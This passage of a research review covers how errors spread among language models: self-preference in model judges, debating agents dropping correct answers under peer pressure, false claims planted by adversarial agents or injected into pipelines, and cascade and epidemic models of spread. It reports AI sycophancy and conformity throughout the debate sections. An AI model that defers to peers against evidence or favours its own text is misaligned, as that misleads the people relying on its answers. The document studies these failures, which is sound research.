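y = μ + writer + chooser + γ

The writer term accounts for how attractive a model's descriptions are to every chooser, and the chooser term accounts for how much a model favours machine text in general. The parameter γ applies only when the writer and the chooser are the same model, so it measures a model's extra preference for its own text.

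For products, models chose their own descriptions in 78.8% of comparisons and other models' descriptions in 77.5%, a difference (γ) of 1.3 percentage points. Across all three datasets, γ was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. For films it was 5.4 points, but this could also be due to chance. The overall analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a true preference of five points, so any preference for a model's own text was probably much smaller than the shared preference for machine text.

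All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, though anyone can repeat his calculations from the public data. Results may differ in other settings. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) covers models that screen job applications. The University of Maryland's Smith School (2026) reports that these models may systematically prefer résumés generated by the same model.

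There is also evidence that models favor text from their own family, the related models that one developer releases in different sizes. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open families in 9,312 comparisons, in which no judge rated its own text. The obvious method, comparing how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others, mixes bias with the quality of the answers. It made the Qwen judge look strongly biased, by 16 points, and the Yi judge unbiased, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four families and Yi's the worst.

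The researchers compared how different judges treated answers from the same model family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three judges averaged 54.4%. For Yi, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%. Both families therefore had a 7.6-point advantage with their own judge, and the advantage across all four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Much of this may come from familiarity, because controlling for how predictable each text was to the judge reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

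A reviewer from another model family could therefore avoid a bias of several points, but it might still favour model-written text over human-written text. If it does, and it also chooses which documents to pass on, it could gradually replace human sources with machine summaries, although none of these experiments followed a chain long enough to test this.

### Preferring a text and believing it

A model can prefer a text without believing its claims. In the product experiments, the two descriptions covered the same item and neither had to contain a false claim. Chae and colleagues' selections contained no factual claims. An experiment can measure belief only if the text conflicts with other evidence or with the model's own answer, as in Gong and colleagues' experiments.

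Some experiments come closer to measuring belief but are hard to interpret. Żatuchin applied his test to work by Tan and colleagues, who gave models a question with one passage from a search and one written by a model. The models relied more on passages they had written themselves, by 14.8 points. But a passage that a model writes from memory repeats what the model already treats as true, so the model might favour the passage because it agrees with the model's answer, even if the model has no preference for its own writing. Another study in his review found self-preference when the prompt was about style, but none when models used passages to answer factual questions.

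Gong and colleagues' results also show no sign that models are especially likely to accept messages written by the same model. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini's messages reduced its own accuracy about as much as that of the four other downstream models. This comparison is rough because the five models differ in ability.

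## Agreement under pressure in debates between models

A model in a pipeline usually reads one upstream message, but a model in a debate reads several answers to a question it has already answered and has to decide whether to change its own. If the others disagree with it, they may have noticed a mistake in its answer, or they may all be wrong in the same way.

### How a debate runs

Most of the experiments below follow a procedure that Yilun Du and colleagues set out in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, released in 2023 and published in 2024. In the first round, each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasons. In the next round, each agent receives the question again with its own previous answer and the other agents' answers and reasons, then writes an updated answer. After one or more rounds of revision, the final answer is either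 the most common one or one that a judge model picks.

Researchers originally hoped that agents would challenge one another's flawed reasoning, point out details others had missed and so reach better answers. Early studies, mostly with several copies of one model, reported gains in arithmetic and strategic reasoning.

Such gains may not come from the discussion. Voting over several attempts often gives better results than a single attempt, and Hao and colleagues' agents changed many answers when asked again with nothing new to read.

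### Right answers lost and gained

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared agents' vote after a debate with a vote on their first answers. They formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and had the agents revise their answers over two rounds. They used 100 questions each from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), with five repetitions. The table shows accuracy before and after debate, in percent, for six of the ten groups.

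| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

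Debate lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA in all ten groups and on MMLU in seven, but raised it on GSM8K in six. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, but some are not. On MMLU, the group with one Llama and two Mistral agents scored 28.0% after debate, lower than either model alone.

Wynn and colleagues also tracked individual answers and found that agents changed from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Reconsidering when outnumbered isn't a fault in itself, since disagreement gives an agent some reason to do so, but the falls in accuracy show that agents too often gave way when they were right.

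### Debate compared with a second attempt

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated the effect of discussion from that of trying again. Teams of ten copies of a small open model answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debates, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers, along with their stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the self-correction condition, each agent got the same kind of revision prompt but saw only its own previous answer. In a third condition, agents saw other agents' reasoning about unrelated problems, to test the effect of extra, irrelevant text.

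GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains difficult questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
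| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Hard | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Qwen's score on GSM-Hard was more than twice as high with debate as with a single attempt, but self-correction scored slightly higher than debate while processing less than a third as much text. Self-correction had the higher score in all six rows, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance.

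The paper attributes much of this to "sycophantic conformity", with rates of up to 85.5% in the main experiments. But that figure includes every agent whose answer matched the most common answer of its peers, even if the agent had held that answer all along. In a follow-up with Qwen3 8B, a model that reasons at length, 94 to 97% of agents matched the majority, but only 2 to 6% had changed their answer in that round.

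For Qwen2.5 7B on GSM-Hard, reading the other agents' answers barely affected how often agents abandoned a right answer. They did so in 6.9% of cases in debate and 6.2% in self-correction. But debate did reduce the variety of answers. On MMLU-Hard, at least one of the ten Qwen agents had the right answer to 87.7% of questions after self-correction but only 74.3% after debate, which left more questions where a vote couldn't select the right answer.

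Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard looks like a different problem. Its agents gave up 70% of their right answers in the final round of debate, but they also agreed with one another less than they did in self-correction. In 100 cases, self-correction produced the right answer and debate did not. In 56 of those, most debating agents had been right in the first round, so following the majority would have kept the right answer. The long prompts may have impaired the model's performance, since it also scored well below self-correction when given unrelated reasoning.

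### Making debaters more or less agreeable

Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, defined sycophancy separately for each role in a debate. A debater is sycophantic when it drops a correct answer to agree with another agent's wrong one, and a judge is sycophantic when it echoes a polished or confident response without assessing it properly. The researchers ran five-round debates between copies of Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

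Their main measure, the disagreement collapse rate, covers debates that start with a disagreement in which at least one agent is right. It is the share of these debates that don't end with every agent giving the right answer. For two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, the rate was 81.7% without a judge and 41.3% with one. This gap overstates how much the judge helped, because the first figure includes debates in which the agents still disagreed at the end, while a judge has to pick an answer. Accuracy rose only from 83.6% to 86.7% with the judge.

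The researchers also had GPT-5-mini rate each debater's sycophancy from 0 to 100. Debaters with higher ratings gave up right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. But the rating instructions described sycophancy partly as changing an answer to match others without independent reasoning, so the two measures overlap, and the correlation can't establish that a wish to agree caused the errors.

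Yao and colleagues ran a better test by changing the debaters' instructions. They wrote eight versions, from one that put accuracy ahead of agreement to one that told the model its main goal was to please the other agents. With two Qwen agents on CommonsenseQA, accuracy ranged only from 82.0 to 83.9% across all combinations of instructions, and was lowest when both agents tried to please. Without such instructions, it was 83.6%. With one Qwen and one Llama agent, accuracy ranged from 79.0 to 82.1%. The largest difference between the best and worst combinations in any setting was 5.9 points, on MMLU-Pro. Similar instructions for the judge made little difference.

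Trying to please does seem to hurt, but the two Qwen agents lost less than two points even when explicitly told to do it. The instructions may have changed the models' behaviour less than their wording suggests, or ordinary debaters may already be quite agreeable.

### Misleading and correcting a model

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduced KAIROS, a benchmark that measures whether a model abandons right answers by deferring to its peers and whether it keeps wrong ones by refusing to. The model first answers multiple-choice questions alone. It then answers them again in a simulated quiz contest with invented peers, whose answers depend on the model's earlier ones.

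A supporting peer repeats the model's answer, whether it is right or wrong. If the model was right, an opposing peer picks the wrong option that was either most or least plausible to the model. If the model was wrong, an opposing peer gives either another plausible wrong answer or the right one. The prompt also contains a history of earlier rounds, in which the peers agreed with the model anywhere from 0 to 100% of the time.

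Resistance, R, is the share of originally right answers that the model keeps. Utility, U, is the share of originally wrong answers that it corrects. If p is its original accuracy, its accuracy among peers is

pR + (1 − p)U

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly alone, then in a debate abandons 30% of its correct answers and corrects 30% of its mistakes. It loses 18 correct answers and gains 12, so its accuracy falls to 54%. A model that is usually right has more correct answers to lose than mistakes to fix, so its accuracy can fall even if its peers mislead and correct it at the same rate.

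Song and colleagues found that the tested models generally lost more accuracy than they gained, but part of this loss comes from the experiment's design. Each peer's behaviour is chosen at random from the three types, only one of which gives the right answer, whether the model was originally right or wrong. The peers are therefore right about a third of the time, and even a sensible reader could lose accuracy by giving them some weight before learning how unreliable they are.

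Before any further training, Qwen2.5 14B corrected 67.1% of its mistakes when peers who had never agreed with it gave the right answer. It abandoned 26.4% of its right answers when such peers gave the least plausible wrong answer, so in these conditions it was easier to correct than to mislead.

Past agreement made peers more persuasive, especially when they were wrong. When its peers had always agreed with it before, the model corrected 72.5% of its mistakes but lost 48.8% of its right answers. The benchmark's term for past agreement is "trust", but agreement doesn't measure accuracy. Two models can agree because both are usually right or because they make the same mistakes.

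*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* found the opposite asymmetry in four open models and seven sets of questions, but it measured both kinds of change against a baseline in which peers gave mixed answers. If some of those peers were already right, a mistaken model would have had some help from the start, leaving less room for improvement. So both studies can be right, and whether a model is easier to mislead than to correct may depend on what its peers say in the baseline.

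### Facts lost in discussion

Agents in a debate can also lose information before they reach an answer. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), each agent received an initial position and part of the evidence on an issue. The study then counted how many of the facts survived each round.

Before the discussion, the agents stated nearly all of their assigned facts. By the final round, the groups had lost between 21.7% and 72.4% of the facts critical to the issue, depending on the model and subject. Individual agents had lost more, between 60.5% and 84.8%.

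Repeated rewriting accounts for only part of this loss. On news topics, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts over three rounds when they had no contact with one another, and 67.8% in full discussion. The agents apparently dropped evidence as they responded to one another, summarised and moved towards agreement. An agent that joined at the end would see the agreement but might not see the facts that had counted against it.

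### Why repeated claims are hard to dislodge

Models can keep repeating a false claim while facts disappear from their discussion. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, Chidichimo (2026) studied this in Terrarium, a simulated environment where agents arrange meetings through shared message boards. Adversarial agents had falsely claimed that one participant was travelling all week. Chidichimo took 220 cases in which another agent had accepted the claim and asked that agent again whether the participant was travelling, with different messages removed from its conversation.

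| Messages removed | False answers |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| The single most necessary message | 50% |
| A random set, as large as the selected set | 41% |
| The selected set | 2% |

Correct answers rose from 18% with the full conversation to 80% without the selected set, which averaged 8.2 of 16.8 messages. The set's size alone doesn't explain the result, since removing the same number of messages at random still left 41% of answers false.

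To choose the messages, Chidichimo had Llama 3.3 70B estimate the support h for the false answer. This is the base-2 logarithm of the odds of the false answer against its alternative, limited to between 0 and 4. A support of 0 means even odds or worse, and 4 means odds of at least 16 to 1. If M is the full set of messages, then for message i:

necessity = h(M) − h(M without i)

sufficiency = h(i alone) − h(no messages)

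Suppose three messages repeat the same claim and any one of them alone can raise support from 0 to 4. Removing one leaves support at 4 because the other two remain, so each message has a necessity of 0 but a sufficiency of 4. Removing all three returns support to 0. Chidichimo calls such messages redundant and classified 188 of the 220 cases this way.

The upper limit of 4 hides changes above that level, which can make messages look more redundant than they are. But the agents' behaviour fits the classification. In a separate experiment with constructed conversations, three interchangeable messages supported a forbidden action. The agent still took that action 99% of the time without the strongest message, but only 10% of the time without the selected group.

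The Terrarium experiment shows why correcting one message may achieve little. If two debaters adopt a third debater's mistake and the third then withdraws it, a reader still finds two agents making the claim, though their only evidence for it may have been the withdrawn message. The experiment doesn't measure how much each repetition added to the agents' belief, because they had already accepted the claim at the start.

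### Wanting to agree or miscounting the evidence

Calling these errors sycophancy suggests that the models favor agreement over accuracy. They may instead be treating their peers' answers as evidence and overestimating how independent those answers are.

Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a yes/no question, and three peers who are each right 70% of the time all give the other answer. If the peers worked independently, their answers multiply the odds against the model's answer by about 12.7, and its confidence should fall to about 24%. If two of them copied the first, the three answers count as only one piece of evidence, and its confidence should fall to about 63%. The model should change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second, even though the peers' messages could look the same in both.

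Copies of one model are far from independent even before they read one another's answers. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's first round on MMLU-Hard, an average of 87.2% of the Qwen agents gave their team's most common answer, but a single agent was right only 57.3% of the time. At least about 30% of all answers were therefore wrong and matched the team's most common answer. Once agents read one another's answers, agreement is even weaker evidence that an answer is right. An extreme case is an informational cascade, in which each agent follows earlier ones and adds no judgement of its own.

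Several results fit this explanation at least as well as a wish to agree. Wynn and colleagues found that a prompt rewarding only correct answers did not reduce harmful changes, although it should have made pleasing the other agents less attractive. Yao and colleagues instructed models to be more or less agreeable, which had modest effects. In Shapira and colleagues' tests with users, models gave a false belief about as much weight whether or not the user would see the answer.

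None of this rules out sycophancy. A model may have learned in training to agree and keep doing so whatever its instructions, and "sycophancy" remains a reasonable name for a critic that stops criticising. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) has each agent write a private estimate and a public answer in every round, which can help separate the two explanations. An agent that changes only its public answer is withholding dissent, while one that changes both may have been persuaded by the evidence, or by a count of answers that it wrongly took to be independent.

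A more direct test would keep the peers' answers the same and vary whether the prompt says they worked separately or copied one another. If a model ignored that difference, telling it to be less agreeable would probably not solve the problem.

### When discussion helps

Debate seems most useful when a message gives an agent information it lacks and can check. That may be why Wynn and colleagues found more gains on GSM8K, where an agent can follow a calculation step by step, than on CommonsenseQA, where the disputed options are often matters of judgement. Even on GSM8K, debate raised the accuracy of their group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents to 92.8%, but a developer could have done as well with GPT-4o-mini alone, which scored 93.2%.

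Mixing models sometimes helps much more. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's follow-up tests, a team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate, compared with 50.0% after self-correction. In debate, the all-Llama team scored 39.3% and the all-Ministral team 20.7%. But the same mixed team did worse with debate than with self-correction on MMLU-Hard, and a team of Qwen and Llama agents did worse with debate on both tasks. These tests show that a mixture can work, but they used only one run of 100 questions per task and don't show how to choose which models to mix.

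Debate may also help models that reason at length. It raised the accuracy of a Qwen3 8B team on MMLU-Hard from 86% to 90%, compared with 87% after self-correction, but accuracy on GSM-Hard fell slightly. Yao and colleagues got their best result, 74.2% on MMLU-Pro, with two Qwen debaters, one Llama debater and a judge, compared with 66.5% for Qwen alone. They didn't test a simple vote among the same three debaters, so some of the gain may not have come from discussion.

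The case for discussion is strongest when agents hold different information. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, each agent has some search results that the others lack, and most agents can't find the correct answer alone. A vote on their first answers would therefore often fail, however carefully each agent reasoned. Agents can also share an original document with the whole group, which lets the others check the evidence themselves in a way that a summary or a majority answer does not.

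## How an error spreads along a chain or network

In a pipeline, each later model may repeat an early error, build on it, correct it or leave it out. The simplest estimate of the risk assumes that no model corrects anything and that any mistake spoils the result. If each model independently makes a mistake with probability v, a chain of d models then fails with probability 1 − (1 − v)^d. With a 5% error rate, a chain of four models fails about 19% of the time, and a chain of ten about 40%.

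*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that this figure is an upper limit when later models can correct some of the mistakes. But models from the same family often share biases, so their mistakes aren't independent.

### Informational cascades

Economists studied how errors spread through a sequence of decisions long before language models existed. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that a group can settle on the wrong choice even if everyone in it reasons correctly.

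Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and many others decide in turn whether a claim is true. At the start, the claim is equally likely to be true or false. Each person has a private clue that is right with probability q, independently of the others' clues. Each person also sees the earlier answers, but not the clues behind them.

Ann follows her clue, so Bob can work out what it was. If Bob's clue agrees with hers, he gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out, and we can assume he follows his own. Either way, his answer reveals his clue. If Ann and Bob agree, Carol has two clues pointing one way and at most one pointing the other, so she should give their answer whatever her own clue is. In this situation, called an informational cascade, Carol's answer adds no information, so everyone after her faces the same choice she did.

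If Ann and Bob disagree, their clues cancel out and Carol is in the position Ann was in. The cascade therefore starts with the first pair who agree. Both members of a pair are right with probability q² and both are wrong with probability (1 − q)², so

P(wrong cascade) = (1 − q)² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

With q = 0.7, this is 0.09/0.58, or about 0.155.

The result depends on how people break ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues have Bob toss a coin when his clue conflicts with Ann's answer, so he sometimes repeats her answer against his own clue, and Carol can't tell when he has. This raises the chance of a wrong cascade to about 0.247. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), points out that a slightly overconfident Bob would help the group, because he would always follow his own clue and so reveal it.

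Following the others is sensible for each person, since it cuts their chance of error from 30% to about 15.5%. But the group then ignores nearly all of its members' clues. A majority vote based on 25 independent clues would be wrong less than 2% of the time, whereas a cascade's error rate stays at about 15.5% however many people join.

Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model in 1992. As the survey describes it, people in his model pick a number between 0 and 1 and gain only if they match the correct one. Because a near miss gains them nothing, copying someone's exact guess is better than adjusting it slightly.

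If ten models in a row give the same answer, their agreement may rest on the work of only two. Their agreement also doesn't prove that any of them trusted the others too much. In the theory, the remedy is to pass on the clues along with the answers, since people who can see all the earlier clues eventually settle on the right choice. Cascades are also fragile because so little evidence supports them, so one new public clue can be enough to make the next person use their own clue again.

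### Planted figures in a four-step pipeline

Models in a pipeline also transform one another's claims, which can make an error harder to find. Singh and Pawar measured this in the financial pipeline described earlier, using 140 questions about company filings. Before the Analyst read the Researcher's output, Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong numbers in it, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15 to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

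They then checked every step for the errors in two ways. GPT-4o audited the output without access to the sources. Separately, a program compared the numbers with reference answers, evidence from the filings and the Researcher's original output. The table shows the percentage of planted errors each method detected.

| Text checked | GPT-4o auditor | Comparison with references | Either method |
|---|---|---|---|
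| Researcher | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Analyst | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewer | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

The largest drop came at the step where the Analyst turns raw figures into ratios and growth rates. The Reviewer's step changed little. Neither method detected 82 of the errors (23.7%) in the final reports, although at least one had detected each of them at an earlier step.

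Singh and Pawar interpret the decline as errors becoming harder to recognise, but some of the wrong numbers may have dropped out of the text. In their later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, when there were no checks between steps, 96.8% of the planted figures appeared in the Researcher's output, 92.2% in the Analyst's and 65.9% in the Writer's. A report of 300 to 500 words can't include every figure, and an auditor can't flag a number that isn't in the text. A missing figure does no harm unless a conclusion based on it remains.

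### Why better readers still need the source

A stronger auditor might catch more errors, so Singh and Pawar had four other models examine the Researcher's output, where the errors were easiest to find. Llama 3 70B detected 51.4% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 72.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 75.7% and Qwen3.5-397B 87.0%.

These models detected 71 to 98% of the wrong percentages but only 49 to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. Adding ten points to a 4% profit margin produces a figure that may look odd for the industry, while adding 20% to a large company's costs usually doesn't.

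As in the Boeing example, a plausible wrong number is hard to catch because the text would look the same if the number were right. To catch it, the reader needs other information, such as the filing, a memory of the filing, or another figure that should be consistent with this one.

That makes Qwen's 86% on dollar amounts surprisingly high. It may have memorized some of the filings, which are public, or detected totals that no longer added up. It may also have flagged many correct figures. Singh and Pawar don't report how often these auditors raised false alarms, so the detection rates alone don't show how useful the auditors would be. They also project that Qwen would detect only 60 to 65% of the errors in the final report, but they didn't measure this.

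### A model of spreading claims

Xie and colleagues describe the spread of a false claim with equations like those used for epidemics. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The adoption probability β is the chance that reading one agent who has adopted the claim leads another to adopt it in the next round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent who has adopted the claim drops it. The update rule is

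sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it. The product in the second term runs over every agent j whose messages agent i reads. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of those messages leads agent i to adopt the claim.

Suppose three agents, X, Y and Z, all read one another, with β = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, and only X has adopted the claim. After one round, the probability of adoption is 0.9 for X and 0.3 for each of the others, so average adoption rises from 33% to 50%. In the next round, Y can pick up the claim from either X or Z. The chance that at least one of them passes it on is 1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.9)(1 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 0.34. Y's adoption probability rises to about 0.51 and the average to 61%.

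To predict whether a small error will grow, Xie and colleagues use a matrix A that records which agents read which. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. It measures how strongly the links multiply something that circulates through them. While few agents have adopted the claim, adoption grows by a factor of roughly 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, so it increases if

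βρ(A) > δ

In the example, each agent reads two others, so ρ(A) = 2. The claim spreads because 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, which is greater than 0.1. If β were 0.04, the product would be 0.08 and the claim would die out.

### The threshold misses one-way chains

In a one-way chain, messages never return to an agent that has already passed them on, so ρ(A) = 0 and the condition becomes 0 > δ, which is impossible. The test would therefore never flag a one-way pipeline, however readily its models adopted false claims.

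Xie and colleagues tested a one-way chain of five agents and estimated β at 0.92 and δ at 0.005. By the last round, 92% of the agents had adopted the planted item. An error can get through a chain without multiplying, because it needs only one successful transfer at each handoff. With β = 0.92 and one attempt per handoff, it would get through all four about 72% of the time.

The threshold would also miss the cascade that starts with Ann and Bob, because people in a queue influence only those behind them. It may still be useful for groups that talk back and forth. Xie and colleagues report threshold calculations only for a star, where a central agent exchanges messages with the others, and a mesh, where agents share a conversation. They describe their risk indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction.

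The evidence for the equations is also limited. In the main calibration, the researchers planted a meaningless random codeword and counted an agent as having adopted it if the agent's output contained it. The estimates of β therefore measure copying more than belief. The researchers also fitted two parameters to only four points on each curve, so a close fit is not a demanding test.

In a more realistic test, the starting agent's instructions included an outdated notice about a data source. Every agent came to rely on it in five of six common agent frameworks, and an average of 89.2% did in the sixth. Some of these systems had a reviewer, but it didn't reliably stop the spread. The starting agent had little reason to doubt its own instructions, though, so these rates may not apply to an ordinary mistake.

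In the two star-shaped systems, an error that began with the central agent reached every agent. When it began with a worker, the adoption rate was 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other.

The update rule also treats each message as a separate attempt to persuade, although several messages may repeat the same evidence. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) instead measured how an agent responded to its contacts. In simulated social networks, agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. One agent's measured responses were enough to predict how far posts would spread, but predictions that ignored the number of contacts failed. A model may respond differently to two sharers out of four than to ten out of twenty, even though both are half.

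### Chains in which errors faded

In some chains, later models reduce the number of errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original prompt and every earlier answer.

The researchers split the answers into separate claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where higher scores mean less factual support. The score combined a comparison with reference facts and a model's judgement. In three-model chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy, which they measured separately, fell slightly from 78.9% to 76.9%.

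They also tracked what happened to claims between one answer and the next:

| Change | Share of claims (%) |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2 |
| False claim preserved | 21.3 |
| False claim weakened | 19.4 |
| Deleted | 11.4 |
| False claim amplified | 7.3 |
| Sound claim damaged or wrongly removed | 3.8 |
| Otherwise transformed | 1.6 |

Correction was much more common than amplification. The deletions and damaged claims help explain why accuracy still fell. A model that cuts everything doubtful will remove some errors, but also some true details.

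The fall in the hallucination score may reflect the order of the models as much as the effect of the chain. The averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 the second and Llama 3 70B the third. Llama's overall score, for example, matches the score for the third position to six decimal places. If Llama scores lower than the other models regardless of position, putting it last would lower the final score even if the earlier answers did not improve its own.

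A separate test varied the order of the models. Final scores were 0.263 and 0.271 in the two chains that ended with Llama, and 0.326 and 0.338 in the two that ended with GPT-5.3. GPT-5.3 had averaged 0.418 when it went first in the main experiment, so reading other answers seems to have helped it, but this drop of about 0.09 is smaller than the 0.15 drop in the three-model chains.

### Debates with misinformed members

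A debate can appear to correct an error when the agents that never believed it simply outnumber those that did. Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, tested for this by giving a false passage to none, one, two or all of three agents. No agent was told to deceive. For comparison, the researchers took a majority vote of three independent answers from the same model, with the same number of false passages.

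The researchers used three open models and questions about commonsense reasoning, facts and morality. For the debates, they selected passages that two of these models had confirmed as misleading, so the effects are probably stronger than those of typical misinformation.

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly better than the independent vote. On the moral questions, debate was 7 to 12 percentage points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others instead of being outvoted.

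When uninformed agents disagreed with the misinformed agent, though, they adopted its answer no more often than they adopted each other's answers when they disagreed among themselves. The misinformed agent had more influence partly because it disagreed with the others more often, which gave them more occasions to switch. They also adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24 to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

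When two or three agents had read the false passage, debate often helped, raising accuracy by up to 24 points over the independent vote for two models, GLM-4.7 and GPT-OSS. Llama 3.3 gained on some questions but did about seven points worse on commonsense reasoning. But even where debate helped, groups in which everyone had read the false passage scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that hadn't.

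True information could also spread more effectively than false information. On the commonsense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48 to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three agents. Giving one agent a false passage caused 25 to 28% of the harm of giving it to all three.

### Why studies disagree about whether errors grow

Whether errors grow depends partly on how many there are to begin with. Let e be the share of claims that are wrong, c the chance that the next model corrects a wrong claim, and n the chance that it spoils a correct one. After one handoff, the share of wrong claims is

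e(1 − c) + (1 − e)n

Suppose each model corrects 30% of the wrong claims it reads (c) and introduces errors into 5% of the correct ones (n). After one step, a draft with 40% of its claims wrong falls to 31%, while one with 2% wrong rises to 6.3%. With more steps, both approach n/(n + c), or about 14%. The same models can therefore reduce errors in one test and add them in another, depending on the starting draft. Jamshidi and colleagues describe their chains with an equation of this general form, but they don't estimate its coefficients from their data.

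The chance of correcting an error depends heavily on the information available to later models. In Jamshidi and colleagues' study, all the models had the original question and could draw on general knowledge of topics like photosynthesis. In Singh and Pawar's study, later models had to detect a changed company figure without access to the filing, so the chance of correction would have been much lower.

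The studies also measure different things. Xie and colleagues count the agents that have adopted one claim, Singh and Pawar count the planted errors that a check can find, and Jamshidi and colleagues average over all the claims in an answer. These measures can move in opposite directions. If later models remove nine of ten false claims but all repeat the tenth, the average improves even though one error has spread to every agent.

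*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between an error's origin and the first visible symptom. In one group of systems, invented facts typically took five steps to produce a visible symptom and misread observations took 8.5, though the second figure comes from only ten cases. In one of these systems, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it. Because these figures come from failed runs, they don't measure how often agents catch errors in runs that succeed.

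In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that differences between agents, and the way the agents are arranged, explain much of the variation in how errors affect a system. They measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined those measurements to predict the effect on the whole system. Across six workflows and ten types of task, their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the outcome directly. All the models came from the Qwen family, so the method still needs testing on systems that mix models from different developers.

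## Labels that carry a claim's source and status

In a cascade, a group can recover from a wrong answer if people pass on their clues as well as their answers. Similarly, a provenance record stays with a claim as models pass it on, so that later models have some basis for deciding how much to rely on it.

### What a record contains

A full record contains the claim's source, the evidence for it, its support status (such as "confirmed" or "not checked"), and a history of the models and tools that have handled it. For the wrong Boeing figure of $71.2 billion, the record could name the company's filing and quote the relevant line, which gives $63.1 billion. The Analyst could then catch the error without opening the filing. But this works reliably only if software copies the line from the filing, because the Researcher could repeat its mistake if it wrote the quotation itself.

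*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what agents do and distinguishes links in a record by how they were made. Software can log a link automatically, for example when a model calls a tool. A person or another model can infer one afterwards by judging whether a document supports a claim. Or the model can declare a link itself, for example by writing a citation. Declared links are the weakest, because a model can cite a passage that it didn't use or that doesn't support its claim.

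An automatic log can show that a model read a note before it acted, but not that the note was a good reason for the action. The survey also found little reporting of protection against someone altering the logs later.

### Words, fields and separate logs

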